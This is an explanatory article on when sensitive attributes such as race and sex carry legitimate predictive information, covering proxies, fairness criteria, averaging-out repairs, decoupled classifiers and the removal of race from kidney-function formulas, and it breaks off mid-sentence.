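# Sensitive Attributes as Predictors: When Their Information Is Legitimate and How to Separate It in Learned Representations

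## What does it mean for a sensitive attribute to carry predictive information?

A sensitive attribute is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, whose use in decisions raises moral or legal objections. Such traits often help predict who will fall ill, repay a loan or commit another crime, and people disagree about whether a statistical model should be allowed to use them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that some researchers stress the accuracy race can add to a prediction. Yet subject knowledge usually suggests that race has little or no direct effect on the outcome and predicts it only because it correlates with many social conditions. The dispute is older than machine learning. Economists call the use of such traits for prediction statistical discrimination. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier,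 2022) traces it to work in the 1970s by the economist Phelps, who argued that a firm might treat racial groups differently in pursuit of profit, without hostility.

### Features, labels, scores and decisions

A predictive model uses a person's *features* X, which are recorded facts such as income, blood pressure or the pixels of a scan, to estimate an outcome Y. Y equals 1 if the person has the illness or defaults on the loan, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary training fits the model to past cases to minimize its average error. Ideally, this produces a risk score, r(x) = P(Y = 1 ∣ X = x), the share of people with features x who have the outcome.

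To turn a score into a decision, a bank or hospital has to choose a threshold and act on the people above it. In one of Charpentier's illustrations, a threshold of 60 percent flags about 66 percent of the people who have the bad outcome (the true positive rate) and about 10 percent of those who do not (the false positive rate). A lower threshold raises both rates. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, uses an example in which a bad loan loses six times what a good one earns. Such a lender should want at least a six-in-seven chance of repayment.

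Models learn from a recorded label, which can differ from the true outcome. "Default" on a loan, for instance, has no single definition, so the credit data in *Classification* record whether a person fell 90 days behind on an account, or acquired a public record or a collection notice. In medicine the label is usually a diagnosis, and doctors miss cases. If they miss more cases in one group than in another, the data contain *label bias*.

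Many models turn the features into a list of numbers, the *representation* Z, which a final component turns into a score. Much of the technical work on fairness concerns what Z contains.

An *aware* model receives the sensitive attribute, A, when it predicts, and a *blind* model does not. Other features often act as *proxies* for A, so blindness hides less than one would expect. *Classification* reports that in the United States, visiting Pinterest correlated slightly with being female. One visit reveals almost nothing, but the many such weak signals in a browsing history can together identify a person's sex fairly well. Medical images can be far more revealing. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) trained classifiers to predict patients' groups and measured them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random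 member of the other (0.5 is guessing). On one set of chest X-rays, they reached 0.99 for sex and 0.95 for race, coded as white or non-white. On one set of photographs of the back of the eye, they reached only 0.64 for sex. *Classification* cites other work that predicted sex from such photographs very accurately, so the low figure may reflect the dataset more than how much the eye reveals about sex.

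Removing a sensitive attribute can change a model's error rates for different groups even when it hardly affects overall accuracy. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) compares models with and without sensitive attributes for patients who take medication for opioid addiction. For one type of model, gradient-boosted decision trees, dropping race lowered the AUC only from 0.689 to 0.688, but the false positive rate fell from 57 to 47 percent among Black patients and rose from 30 to 32 percent among white patients.

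### One test, two groups

A sensitive attribute can carry predictive information even when a test works equally well for everyone. Suppose a test gives the right answer for 90 percent of ill people and 90 percent of healthy people in each of two groups. The groups differ only in their *base rate*, the share of members who are ill, which is 10 percent in group a and 30 percent in group b.

Take 1,000 people from each. Group a has 100 ill members, of whom 90 test positive, and 900 healthy members, of whom another 90 test positive. Half of its 180 positives are therefore ill. Group b has 300 ill members and 700 healthy ones, which gives 270 true positives and 70 false ones, so 79 percent of its positives are ill. In general, with base rate p,

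P(ill ∣ positive) = TPR · p / (TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p)),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The test is the same in both groups, and the meaning of a positive result is not.

A blind model that receives only the test result must give every positive the same score. The best such score is the pooled rate of 69 percent (360 ill people among 520 positives), which overstates the risk in group a and understates it in group b. If the hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 60 percent, it will treat all the positives under the blind model but only those in group b under an aware model. With the aware model, 90 healthy people in group a avoid unnecessary treatment, but 90 ill people in that group go without treatment they need.

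The blind model meets some of the main statistical definitions of fairness and fails others. Here Ŷ = 1 means a positive prediction and R is the score.

| Criterion | Requirement | Blind model in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A) is the same in every group | Fails: 18 percent of group a and 34 percent of group b test positive |
| Equalized odds | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y, A) is the same in every group, for the ill and for the healthy | Holds: 90 percent and 10 percent in both |
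| Calibration overall | P(Y = 1 ∣ R = r) = r | Holds: 69 percent of people with that score are ill |
| Calibration by group | P(Y = 1 ∣ R = r, A = a) = r for every group | Fails: the true shares are 50 and 79 percent |

The aware model fixes calibration within each group, but its scores no longer satisfy equalized odds, because an ill person with a positive test now scores 50 in one group and 79 in the other. A more sophisticated model would not remove this conflict. *Classification* proves that when base rates differ, a yes-or-no classifier that makes any false positives cannot have equal error rates across groups and also give positive and negative results that are equally likely to be correct in each group.

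*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(A; Y) = H(A) + H(Y) − H(A, Y), where the entropy H is uncertainty in bits. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, so demographic parity is equivalent to I(A; Ŷ) = 0. In the example, with two groups of equal size, knowing a person's group removes 0.047 of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty about illness. That is only about 6 percent, but it is enough to distinguish a risk of 50 percent from one of 79 percent.

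### When the attribute adds nothing

Now suppose that the illness comes mostly from exposure to a substance at work. Exposed people have a 42 percent risk and unexposed people a 2 percent risk, whichever group they belong to. If 20 percent of group a and 70 percent of group b are exposed, the base rates are again 10 and 30 percent.

A model that receives both the test result and the exposure has no further use for the group. An exposed person with a positive test has an 87 percent risk in either group, and an unexposed one has a 16 percent risk. In symbols, with T for the test and E for exposure,

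P(Y = 1 ∣ T, E, A) = P(Y = 1 ∣ T, E), or Y ⊥ A ∣ (T, E).

The second form, "Y is independent of A given T and E", means that the attribute adds no predictive information once the model has T and E. Group membership still predicts illness when the exposure data are unavailable.

*Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) reports a real example close to this. Its models predicted how jurors were disposed to decide equally well from attitudes alone and from attitudes together with race and gender.

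But this result depends on good measurement. Suppose the records in the example include only half of all exposures. Among people with no recorded exposure, the risk is then 6 percent in group a and 24 percent in group b, because many more people in group b have an unrecorded exposure. Group membership becomes informative again as a stand-in for the missing data. An attribute can thus be predictive because a cause has not been measured, and better measurement may remove the need for the attribute.

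Measuring the cause does not make the groups' results equal either, because more people in group b will still have high scores. Exposure is also a proxy for group membership. If the groups are equally large, 78 percent of exposed people belong to group b. A rule that bans every proxy would therefore ban exposure, the main cause of the disease in the example. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst on the same difficulty in ordinary decisions, where criteria that are "genuinely relevant" can also reliably indicate group membership.

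### Three sources of group information

Exposure explains one kind of difference between groups. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) uses medical images to distinguish three kinds. It divides the features of an image into those caused by the disease and those caused by the sensitive attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the lesion is a disease feature and the pigmentation of the surrounding skin is an attribute feature. The paper calls a dataset unbiased if the attribute features add no information about the label once the disease features are known. "Biased" in this sense means only that group information helps prediction, and is not a moral judgment. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) formally defines each kind before presenting a theorem about removing such information. Below,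 D is the true condition, X_D the disease features, Y the recorded label, and a and b two groups.

**Prevalence** differs when P(D ∣ a) ≠ P(D ∣ b), as in the test example. Age is a recognised risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so detecting signs of age helps a model diagnose it from brain scans. Unequal access to care can produce the same kind of difference in a dataset. A dataset of skin biopsies includes only patients who reach a dermatology clinic. If some racial groups can get there more easily than others, the disease will look more common in one group for reasons unrelated to skin.

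When groups differ in **presentation**, the same condition looks different in each group: P(X_D ∣ D, a) ≠ P(X_D ∣ D, b). Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. A disease can also look more advanced in one region because doctors there refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors elsewhere.

**Annotation** concerns the label, where P(Y ∣ D, a) ≠ P(Y ∣ D, b). Doctors consider age when distinguishing osteoporosis from similar diseases, so two patients with the same features on a scan may rightly receive different diagnoses. By contrast, a language model that labels chest X-rays from their written reports may be more accurate in English than in Spanish. Patients whose doctors write in Spanish then get worse labels, and an image model trained on those labels will learn the errors.

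Each source thus has one version that a model should plausibly use and another that it should not. Jones, Castro and colleagues argue that it is impossible to distinguish the two versions from observational data alone. For example, the recorded base rates of 10 and 30 percent could reflect a real difference in illness, or a true rate of 30 percent in both groups with doctors missing two thirds of the cases in group a. A table of group against diagnosis would be identical in both cases. In the second case, the aware model's lower score for group a would repeat the doctors' mistake, but the model would still pass a check of calibration against the recorded labels.

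Their rule of thumb is to imagine deploying the model in an unbiased setting and ask whether the difference would still exist. If it would disappear, the model should probably not rely on it. This works well when the difference comes from faulty labels, which better labelling would correct. It helps less when an illness is more common in one group because that group is poorer. That difference will certainly persist at deployment, but people disagree about whether the imagined unbiased setting should include it.

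### Three different demands

People who say that a model should "not use" race may be asking for any of three things. The mildest is blindness, which means that race is not among the inputs. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists this as "fairness under unawareness". Anyone can check it by reading the list of inputs, but it still allows the model to use proxies for race.

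A stronger demand is that the attribute should not influence the output. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, describe this as invariance of the model, meaning that the prediction would stay the same if only the attribute changed. The difficulty is deciding what else to hold fixed. In the worked example, changing a person's group on the form while holding exposure fixed does not change the score. But if belonging to group b leads people into the hazardous jobs, a person who had always belonged to group a might never have been exposed. Whether the group should then count as influencing the score depends on which causal routes one accepts as fair.

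The most far-reaching requirement is that the representation Z be independent of the attribute A (Z ⊥ A), so that nobody could predict a person's group from Z better than by guessing. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this implies demographic parity, because a score computed from Z alone has the same distribution in every group if Z does. A different version requires independence among people with the same label (Z ⊥ A ∣ Y). It implies equalized odds and still allows Z to reveal something about the group when base rates differ.

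Meeting one demand can mean breaking another. A blind model that predicts breast cancer correctly will give more positive results for women than for men, so its representation must carry information about sex. In the exposure example, a representation made up of the test result and the exposure also reveals the group. To hide the group, a model would have to record some exposed people in group b as unexposed, or some unexposed people in group a as exposed, and it would have to use their group to choose them. Petersen and colleagues make the general point that when groups really differ, an invariant representation can require a model to treat similar people from different groups differently.

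A representation can contain a sensitive attribute without the model using it for diagnosis. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) measures how well a patient's age, race and sex can be predicted from the representations of chest X-ray models. For one model, RAD-DINO, the AUC was 0.90 for age, 0.78 for race and 1.00 for sex. The component that turns the representation into a diagnosis may rely heavily on this information or ignore it, and the AUCs don't measure how much the diagnosis depends on it. They also depend on which patients are tested. Parikh and colleagues show that a representation with no trace of the attribute in one population can reveal it in another where the disease has become more common in one group, even though the model is the same.

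## Is it better to hide the attribute from a model or to use it openly?

The simplest safeguard against discrimination is to leave the sensitive attribute out of the model, which computer scientists call *fairness through unawareness*. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, surveyed eight American tools for policing, bail, sentencing and parole and found that all of them leave out race. Three also leave out some features that correlate with race, such as education or neighborhood. But the tools still use charges or criminal history, which also correlate with race.

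The alternative is to give the model the attribute and control how the model uses it. Which approach works better depends largely on how much the other features reveal about the attribute and whether those features mean the same thing in every group.

### How a proxy takes over the attribute's weight

Suppose an outcome follows the rule y = x + 2a. The sensitive attribute a is 0 for half the population and 1 for the other half, and x is independent of a. The data also include a proxy p, which matches a for 80 percent of the people in each group but has no effect on y. A linear model trained on x, a, and p recovers the rule exactly and gives p a weight of zero.

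Now delete a. Among people with p = 1, 80 percent have a = 1, so their average outcome at a given x is x + 1.6. Among people with p = 0, only 20 percent have a = 1, and the average is x + 0.4. The best blind model is therefore

ŷ = 0.4 + x + 1.2p.

The proxy now has a weight of 1.2, although it affects nothing. At the same x, the average predictions for the two groups differ by 0.72, which is more than a third of the original difference of 2. The blind model also makes a new kind of error for the one in five people with a = 0 who have p = 1, predicting x + 1.6 when their true outcome is x.

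Economists call this omitted-variable bias. In the example,

weight on p = β_p + β_a · α,

where β_p is the proxy's own effect, β_a is the attribute's effect, and α is the difference in the average of a between people with p = 1 and people with p = 0. That gives 0 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. A proxy that matched a for 99 percent of people would get a weight of 1.96, and deleting the attribute would then achieve almost nothing.

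The same thing happens in models that are not linear. If x now stands for all the remaining features, an ideal blind model predicts

blind(x) = Σ_a P(a ∣ x) · aware(x, a).

For a person with features x, the prediction of a blind model, which isn't given the attribute, is an average of the predictions an aware model, which is given it, would make for each group. Each group's prediction is weighted by the chance that someone with features x belongs to that group. A blind model therefore still uses the attribute to the extent that the other features reveal it.

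Hiding a different feature can make people rely more on a sensitive attribute. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) cites research on "ban the box" policies, which stop American employers from seeing applicants' criminal records. The policies reduced the job prospects of minorities who already faced discrimination. A likely reason is that, without the records, employers used race to guess whether an applicant had one.

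### Fitting with the attribute and averaging it out

The economists Pope and Sydnor proposed a fix in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). They fit the model with the attribute included, so that the proxies' weights don't absorb the attribute's effect. Then, when making predictions, they replace each person's value of the attribute with the population average.

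In the example, the first step gives y = x + 2a + 0p. The average of a is 0.5, so the second step gives ŷ = x + 1. The proxy has a weight of zero, and everyone with the same x gets the same prediction.

Deleting p along with a would have produced the same model. The repair is more useful when the proxy also affects the outcome directly. Suppose the true rule is y = x + p + 2a. A blind model gives p a weight of 2.2, and deleting p removes a real cause. The repair gives p its correct weight of 1. In the general formula, the repair replaces P(a ∣ x), which varies with a person's features, with P(a), which is the same for everyone.

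The repair makes predictions less accurate. In the original example, the mean squared error is 0 for the aware model, 0.64 for the blind model, and 1 for the repaired model. Every repaired prediction is off by 1, too high when a = 0 and too low when a = 1. If y is the cost of a customer's insurance claims, customers with a = 0 subsidize those with a = 1, which a society may want. If y is the severity of an illness, the model understates it for every patient with a = 1. The repair therefore suits cases where people have already decided that the attribute's own contribution should not count.

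Yang and Dobbie apply the method to bail, beginning with an invented set of 100 defendants. Half are Black and half are white, and 80 percent of the Black defendants and 30 percent of the white ones have a criminal record. In a model that includes race, a record raises the predicted chance of missing a court date by 54 percentage points. Without race, the increase is 71 points, because the record also stands in for race. The average predicted risks of Black and white defendants differ by 60 points in the model that includes race, 35 in the one that omits it, and 27 in the repaired one. The 27-point gap comes entirely from the difference in criminal records.

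They then used real data from New York City, covering 264,379 cases between 2008 and 2013 in which a Black or white man was released before trial. Being Black raised the predicted chance of missing a court date by 3.5 percentage points. Deleting race shifted some of this effect onto other features. For example, a drunk-driving charge lowered the prediction by 7.2 points instead of 6.4, because white defendants faced that charge more often.

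Yang and Dobbie simulated a policy of releasing the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk. They also tried fitting the model on white defendants only and then applying it to everyone.

| Model | Black share of released defendants | Released defendants who missed a court date |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Blind | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Fitted with race, then averaged | 70.4% | 8.40% |
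| Fitted on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Yang and Dobbie estimate that averaging race out would release about 1,700 more Black defendants across the city over the five years than the blind model would. Since the total number of releases is fixed, about 1,700 fewer white defendants would be released. They also estimate 8 additional missed appearances, although the rates in the table imply a few dozen, which is still a small number.

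However, deleting race accounts for most of the change, raising the Black share by 5.9 points, and the repair adds only 0.9. The proxies in these data are weak, since the other features together explain only 8.5 percent of the variation in race. The repair also matters less when a city releases more people, raising the Black share by only 0.05 points at a release rate of 90 percent.

The method cannot correct an inaccurate feature. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, Black defendants' criminal records overstate what they did, and the repaired model still uses those records. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge this and know of no systematic solution. They suggest that fitting the model on white defendants may help, because their records may be more accurate. But even a model fitted on accurate records will overstate the risk of defendants whose records are inflated.

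Insurers face the same problem with proxies. Since December 2012, insurers in the European Union have had to set premiums without regard to gender, and Ben-Porat and colleagues note that the gap between what men and women pay eventually widened. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues apply the repair to insurance in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* (2022). An insurer estimates expected claims with the attribute included, then averages over the groups, using the same group shares for every customer. It must know the attribute for the customers whose data it uses to fit the model. The premiums may not add up to the total expected claims, in which case the insurer has to adjust them.

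### How much difference hiding it makes in practice

An image can carry information about a sensitive attribute that no separate field records, so leaving race out of a patient's file does not prevent an image model from using it. Gichoya and colleagues showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that models could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans, which human experts cannot do. On chest X-rays, the AUC was above 0.9. Body mass index, breast density and the distribution of diseases explained little of this ability, and the models could still identify race when the researchers degraded the images. Later work supports this finding, including the chest X-ray classifiers of Jones and Glocker and the tests of RAD-DINO described earlier.

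With ordinary records, including or excluding sensitive attributes often makes little difference to accuracy. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (2021), Yu, Lee and Kizilcec used the records of a large American university to predict which students would drop out after a year, with and without gender, minority status, financial need and whether the student was the first in the family to attend college. Including these attributes did not change overall performance and made the predictions only marginally fairer by the measures they used. Yang and Dobbie describe similar results for two tools outside education. The developers of a tool that predicts violence by psychiatric patients found that removing race changed its accuracy "only trivially", and officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, left race out of a child-welfare model partly because it had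 not significantly improved accuracy.

Such results may occur because the attribute adds nothing once the model has the other features, as with exposure at work in the earlier example, or because the other features reveal the attribute so well that a blind model uses it anyway. Overall accuracy cannot show which explanation is correct. It can also hide changes in the error rates of particular groups, as in the study of opioid treatment.

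*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) uses the small difference in accuracy to defend unawareness. *Model multiplicity* means that many models can fit the same data about equally well and still make different decisions about particular people. Austrian officials defended using gender in an algorithm that allocated job training by saying that its predictions reflected people's real chances in the labor market. Höltgen and Oliver reply that a model's predictions are not simply the true probabilities. If a blind model is just as accurate and its decisions differ less between groups, the officials need a reason to prefer the aware one.

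Changing predictions for people near the decision threshold can greatly change a group's rate of positive predictions with little loss of accuracy. Suppose someone has a 52 percent chance of finding work. Predicting "yes" is right 52 percent of the time and predicting "no" 48 percent, so reversing the prediction lowers accuracy for that person by only 4 points. If 10 percent of the population are in this position, reversing all their predictions lowers overall accuracy by 0.4 points. But if they all belong to a group that makes up half the population, it changes that group's rate of positive predictions by 20 points.

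Logistic regression, one of the most common statistical models, makes this effect stronger. It adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of everyone in a group. Adding 0.75 raises a probability of 90 percent to 95 percent, but raises one of 50 percent to 68 percent. If the decision threshold is 50 percent, group membership therefore shifts probabilities most near the threshold, where a shift can change the decision.

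Höltgen and Oliver illustrate this by using New York census data to predict whether people earn at least $50,000 a year. A model that used only education was 69.9 percent accurate, and one that used education and sex was 70.0 percent accurate. The second model gave a positive prediction to men with an associate's degree, but to women only if they had a master's degree. It also underestimated the share of women near the threshold who earned that much, because its single weight on sex fitted the overall difference between men and women but was inaccurate for these cases, which mattered most.

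They repeated the comparison on American data about income and employment and on Swiss data about jobseekers, with both logistic regression and decision trees. Removing the attribute lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent, and sometimes raised it. The difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions fell by roughly 15 to 80 percent.

This is good evidence that developers should test a blind model before assuming an aware one is better. It is less conclusive about decisions that depend on the size of a person's risk. Höltgen and Oliver mostly study yes-or-no predictions at a 50 percent threshold, and they treat a smaller difference between groups as an improvement. That makes sense when a positive prediction brings a benefit such as job training and the information the attribute adds is doubtful. If the prediction leads to surgery, a smaller difference may mean that some patients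 have operations they do not need.

### When a feature means different things in different groups

Hiding an attribute does the most damage when people need it to interpret the other features. Suppose a lender knows one fact about each applicant, x, which is 0 or 1. In group A, 90 percent of people with x = 1 repay their loans, compared with 30 percent of those with x = 0. In group B, the pattern is reversed. The groups are the same size, and half of each has x = 1.

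| Share who repay | x = 1 | x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 30% |
| Group B | 30% | 90% |
| Everyone | 60% | 60% |

The lender loses money unless at least 70 percent of borrowers repay. A blind model predicts 60 percent for every applicant, so the lender lends to nobody. An aware model identifies the applicants with a 90 percent chance of repaying, who make up half of each group. With 1,000 people in each group, the lender makes 500 loans per group, and 450 borrowers per group repay. Both groups and the lender do better than under the blind model, and the aware model satisfies demographic parity.

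Averaging the attribute out does not help here. The average of 90 and 30 percent is 60 percent whether x is 0 or 1, so the repaired model also rejects everyone. The repair removes what the attribute adds to the prediction, but in this example the attribute is useful only for interpreting x.

Ben-Porat and colleagues use a similar case, with repayment rates of two thirds and one third, to prove that unawareness can leave every group worse off. Real patterns are rarely so symmetrical, but some do reverse between groups. The researchers mention evidence that having children goes with more time at work for men and less for women. A model that predicts working hours without knowing gender would have to average these opposite relationships.

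A more common problem is that a score measures the same thing for everyone, but the same score indicates different levels of risk in different groups. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel showed in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that in Broward County, Florida, women reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score. A woman's risk was about the same as that of a man who scored two points lower on the ten-point scale. A judge who applies the same cutoff to both sexes will therefore detain some women who are less likely to reoffend than men who go free. Using sex openly in the model would correct this error. Doctors have long given similar reasons for including race in some clinical formulas, a practice that has proved far more controversial.

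### A separate model for each group

Some models cannot make full use of the attribute even when they are given it. Logistic regression adds a constant for group membership but uses the same weight on x for everyone. It cannot learn that x = 1 predicts a better outcome in group A and a worse one in group B, so in the lending example it predicts 60 percent for everyone even when it is given the attribute.

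*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) measures this problem as the *cost of coupling*. This is the difference in error rate between the best single model and the best set of separate models, one for each group, on the data where that difference is greatest. For linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size, it can be at least 25 percentage points. Whenever the cost is above zero, there are data on which any single model is less accurate for some group than a separate model could be.

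Their solution is to train *decoupled classifiers*:

1. Divide the training data by group. Within each group, train several classifiers that approve different numbers of people, and keep the most accurate one for each number.
2. Choose a *joint loss*, which is a formula that scores a combination of classifiers by their errors and by the differences they produce between groups.
3. Calculate the joint loss for every combination and choose the lowest.
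4. For each new person, use the classifier for that person's group.

For two groups and a preference for demographic parity, the joint loss can be

L = λ · (error rate) + (1 − λ) · |q_A − q_B|,

where q_A and q_B are the shares of each group that the classifiers approve, and λ sets the importance of accuracy. Suppose the groups are the same size and each has two candidate classifiers. In group A, one approves 50 percent of people with 15 percent errors, and the other approves 40 percent with 17 percent errors. In group B, one approves 20 percent with 15 percent errors, and the other approves 40 percent with 21 percent errors.

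| Approved in A | Approved in B | Error rate | Difference | Joint loss at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 15% | 30 points | 0.180 |
| 40% | 20% | 16% | 20 points | 0.168 |
| 50% | 40% | 18% | 10 points | 0.164 |
| 40% | 40% | 19% | 0 points | 0.152 |

At λ = 0.8, the method selects equal approval rates, with error 4 points higher. At λ = 1, the difference between groups has no weight, and the method selects the first row. Whoever sets λ has to state how much accuracy they would give up for parity.

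The method requires one condition, which Dwork and colleagues call monotonicity. If the number of people approved in each group stays the same, making fewer errors must never increase the joint loss. Otherwise the first step might discard a classifier that belongs to the best combination. Demographic parity meets this condition, but a penalty for unequal false negative rates does not, because improving the classifier for one group can widen the difference between the groups' rates.

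Dividing the data can also leave a small group with too few cases to train a good model. Dwork and colleagues address this with *transfer learning*, in which data from one group help to train the model for another. A simple version trains each group's model on everyone's data but gives less weight to people outside the group. This works well when the groups share most patterns, but it can make the model less accurate when they don't.

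Dwork and colleagues tested decoupling on 47 public datasets. It improved performance on many and reduced it on far fewer. The datasets did not identify sensitive attributes, so they used the first yes-or-no feature in each as a substitute. The results therefore show that decoupling can work as a technique, but give little evidence of how much real demographic groups would gain. They also warn that someone could choose a joint loss in order to discriminate, that some places prohibit separate models for tasks such as hiring, and that it is unclear how finely to divide people by combinations of race, sex and other traits.

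Ustun, Liu and Parkes add a guarantee in *Fairness without Harm* (2019). Let R_a(h) be the average error of model h for people in group a. Each group's own model, h_a, must satisfy two conditions:

R_a(h_a) ≤ R_a(h_pooled) and R_a(h_a) ≤ R_a(h_b) for every other group b.

The first condition means that a group does at least as well with its own model as with a model trained on everyone. The second means that it would not do better with another group's model. If both hold, accuracy gives no group a reason to prefer different treatment. The guarantee applies to group averages, so some members can still get worse predictions. It also assumes that people want accuracy, but a loan applicant may prefer a less accurate model that approves more people.

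*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025, for AAAI 2026) applies the idea to medical images. Many fairness methods narrow the gap between groups by making predictions worse for some or all of them. On a set of skin images, one such method cut the difference in AUC between men and women from 2.8 to 0.8 points, but overall AUC fell from 84.1 to 82.2, and even the worse-off group's AUC fell by a point. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues require that no group do worse than it would under ordinary training.

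Their method first trains a pooled model on all patients. It then trains a second set of representations to separate the groups, by rewarding the model when its representation reveals a patient's group and by pulling together patients who share both a group and a diagnosis. Each group gets its own classifier that uses these representations. The researchers then compare the pooled model with each group's own model on data held back from training. One version of the method picks the better model for each group. Another chooses the combination with the smallest difference between groups, excluding any that makes predictions for a group less accurate than the pooled model's.

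On the skin images, with patients divided by age, the new method raised AUC for the worst-off group from 75.1 to 76.0 and overall AUC from 84.1 to 84.6. Plain decoupled classifiers, which shared one representation, reduced the worst-off group's AUC to 73.7. On a dataset of eye scans with groups of nearly equal size, however, the plain classifiers did considerably better than the new method. With patients divided by gender, they raised overall AUC from 81.6 to 84.4, while the new method raised it to 82.3.

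Tan and colleagues report that only their method consistently avoided harm across the datasets they tested. The gains were often less than one point, and the figures are averages of three runs. The protection also depends on the held-back data resembling the patients the model will later assess. If a hospital's patients change, a model that passed the test may start to harm one of the groups.

### Forcing a blind model to produce equal outcomes

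Some methods try to equalize results between groups without giving the finished model the attribute. They use it only during training, to bring the groups' approval rates closer together. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley show what can go wrong in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, using a simulated hiring dataset that records years of work experience and hair length.

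In the data, women on average have less experience and longer hair than men, and hair length has nothing to do with the job. An ordinary model does not use hair length. It hires on experience with 96 percent accuracy, but it hires women at 26 percent of the rate for men. The researchers then required a blind model, which is not given gender, to make the rates nearly equal. Because it could not favor women directly, it favored people with long hair.

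The hiring rates were almost equal, and accuracy fell to 74 percent. Some long-haired men got jobs they otherwise would not have. Some short-haired women with enough experience to be hired under the ordinary model lost out to less experienced people with longer hair. The method penalized some members of the group it was supposed to help for an irrelevant trait.

Forcing parity differs from averaging the attribute out, although both methods use the attribute only in training. Averaging would give hair length a weight of zero, because hair has no effect of its own, and would leave in place the difference in hiring rates that comes from experience. Forcing parity requires the model to cancel that difference, which a blind model can do only through proxies such as hair length.

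Lipton and colleagues prove that using the attribute openly is at least as accurate as hiding it when both approaches hire the same share of each group. Suppose an employer has already chosen those shares. Hiring someone with probability p of being suitable, instead of rejecting them, changes expected accuracy by 2p − 1. The best policy is therefore to hire the people with the highest p in each group, using separate thresholds for men and women. Any blind rule that hires the same shares either chooses the same people or replaces some of them with less promising candidates. Separate thresholds also preserve the order of suitability within each group. An employer can choose not to raise the threshold for women, so that every woman the ordinary model would hire is still hired.

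If the other features reveal sex completely, a flexible blind model can reproduce these separate thresholds exactly and make the same decisions as a model that uses sex openly. Employers who must use blind models but want equal hiring rates also have an incentive to collect more features like hair length, which reveal an applicant's sex but are irrelevant to the job.

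## What happened when medicine took race out of its formulas?

Doctors use short formulas to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work or how likely the patient is to have a heart attack. For decades, many of these formulas included race. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions moving away from this practice. The effect of removing race is unusually easy to study because the formulas are public and have few inputs. Researchers can calculate each patient's result with and without race and see whose treatment would change.

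### The kidney formula

The *glomerular filtration rate* (GFR) is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, in milliliters per minute for a body of standard size. Measuring it directly requires infusing a chemical and tracking how fast the body clears it, so doctors usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove. More creatinine suggests weaker kidneys, but it can also mean more muscle, so the formulas adjust for age and sex.

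In 1999 researchers added race, because Black patients in their data had more creatinine than white patients with the same measured GFR. Umeukeje, Koonce and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, report that the race term raised Black patients' estimated GFR (eGFR) by 21.2 percent in one common formula, MDRD, and by 15.9 percent in its 2009 successor, CKD-EPI. The successor had the form

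eGFR = f(creatinine, age, sex) × 1.159 for Black patients,

and everyone else's estimate was f alone.

Rungkitwattanakul, Chaijamorn and colleagues (2022), in *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, imagine a 45-year-old man with a white father, a Black mother and a creatinine level of 2.5 milligrams per deciliter. His eGFR is about 30 if the clinic records him as white and about 35 if it records him as Black. American doctors refer patients to a kidney specialist at an eGFR of about 30, so he gets a referral only if he is recorded as white.

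The race term fitted some populations much better than others. Umeukeje and colleagues reviewed twelve studies that compared eGFR with measured GFR in Black adults, and most found that the estimates were more accurate without the term. But in pooled American data on 2,601 Black participants, the median error was zero with the term, and the estimates were 4 units too low without it. In a study of 494 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ivory Coast, the estimates were 13 units too high with the term and had no average error without it. The term seems to have described the Americans in particular studies better than it described Black people in general.

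It also depended on who counted as Black. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that only 12 percent of the patients used to develop the 1999 formula were Black, and that staff assigned ethnicity, probably from skin color. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues note that the investigators amended this account in 2021 and said that participants had reported their own ethnicity.

That same year, a task force of two American kidney organizations recommended a new formula, fitted to everyone's data without race. Some hospitals had already deleted the race term from the old formula, which has a different effect. Deleting the term applies to Black patients the formula that fits everyone else. Refitting produces a compromise between the groups, much like the blind models in the previous section. The developers of the new formula compared all three versions with measured GFR and found these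 median errors:

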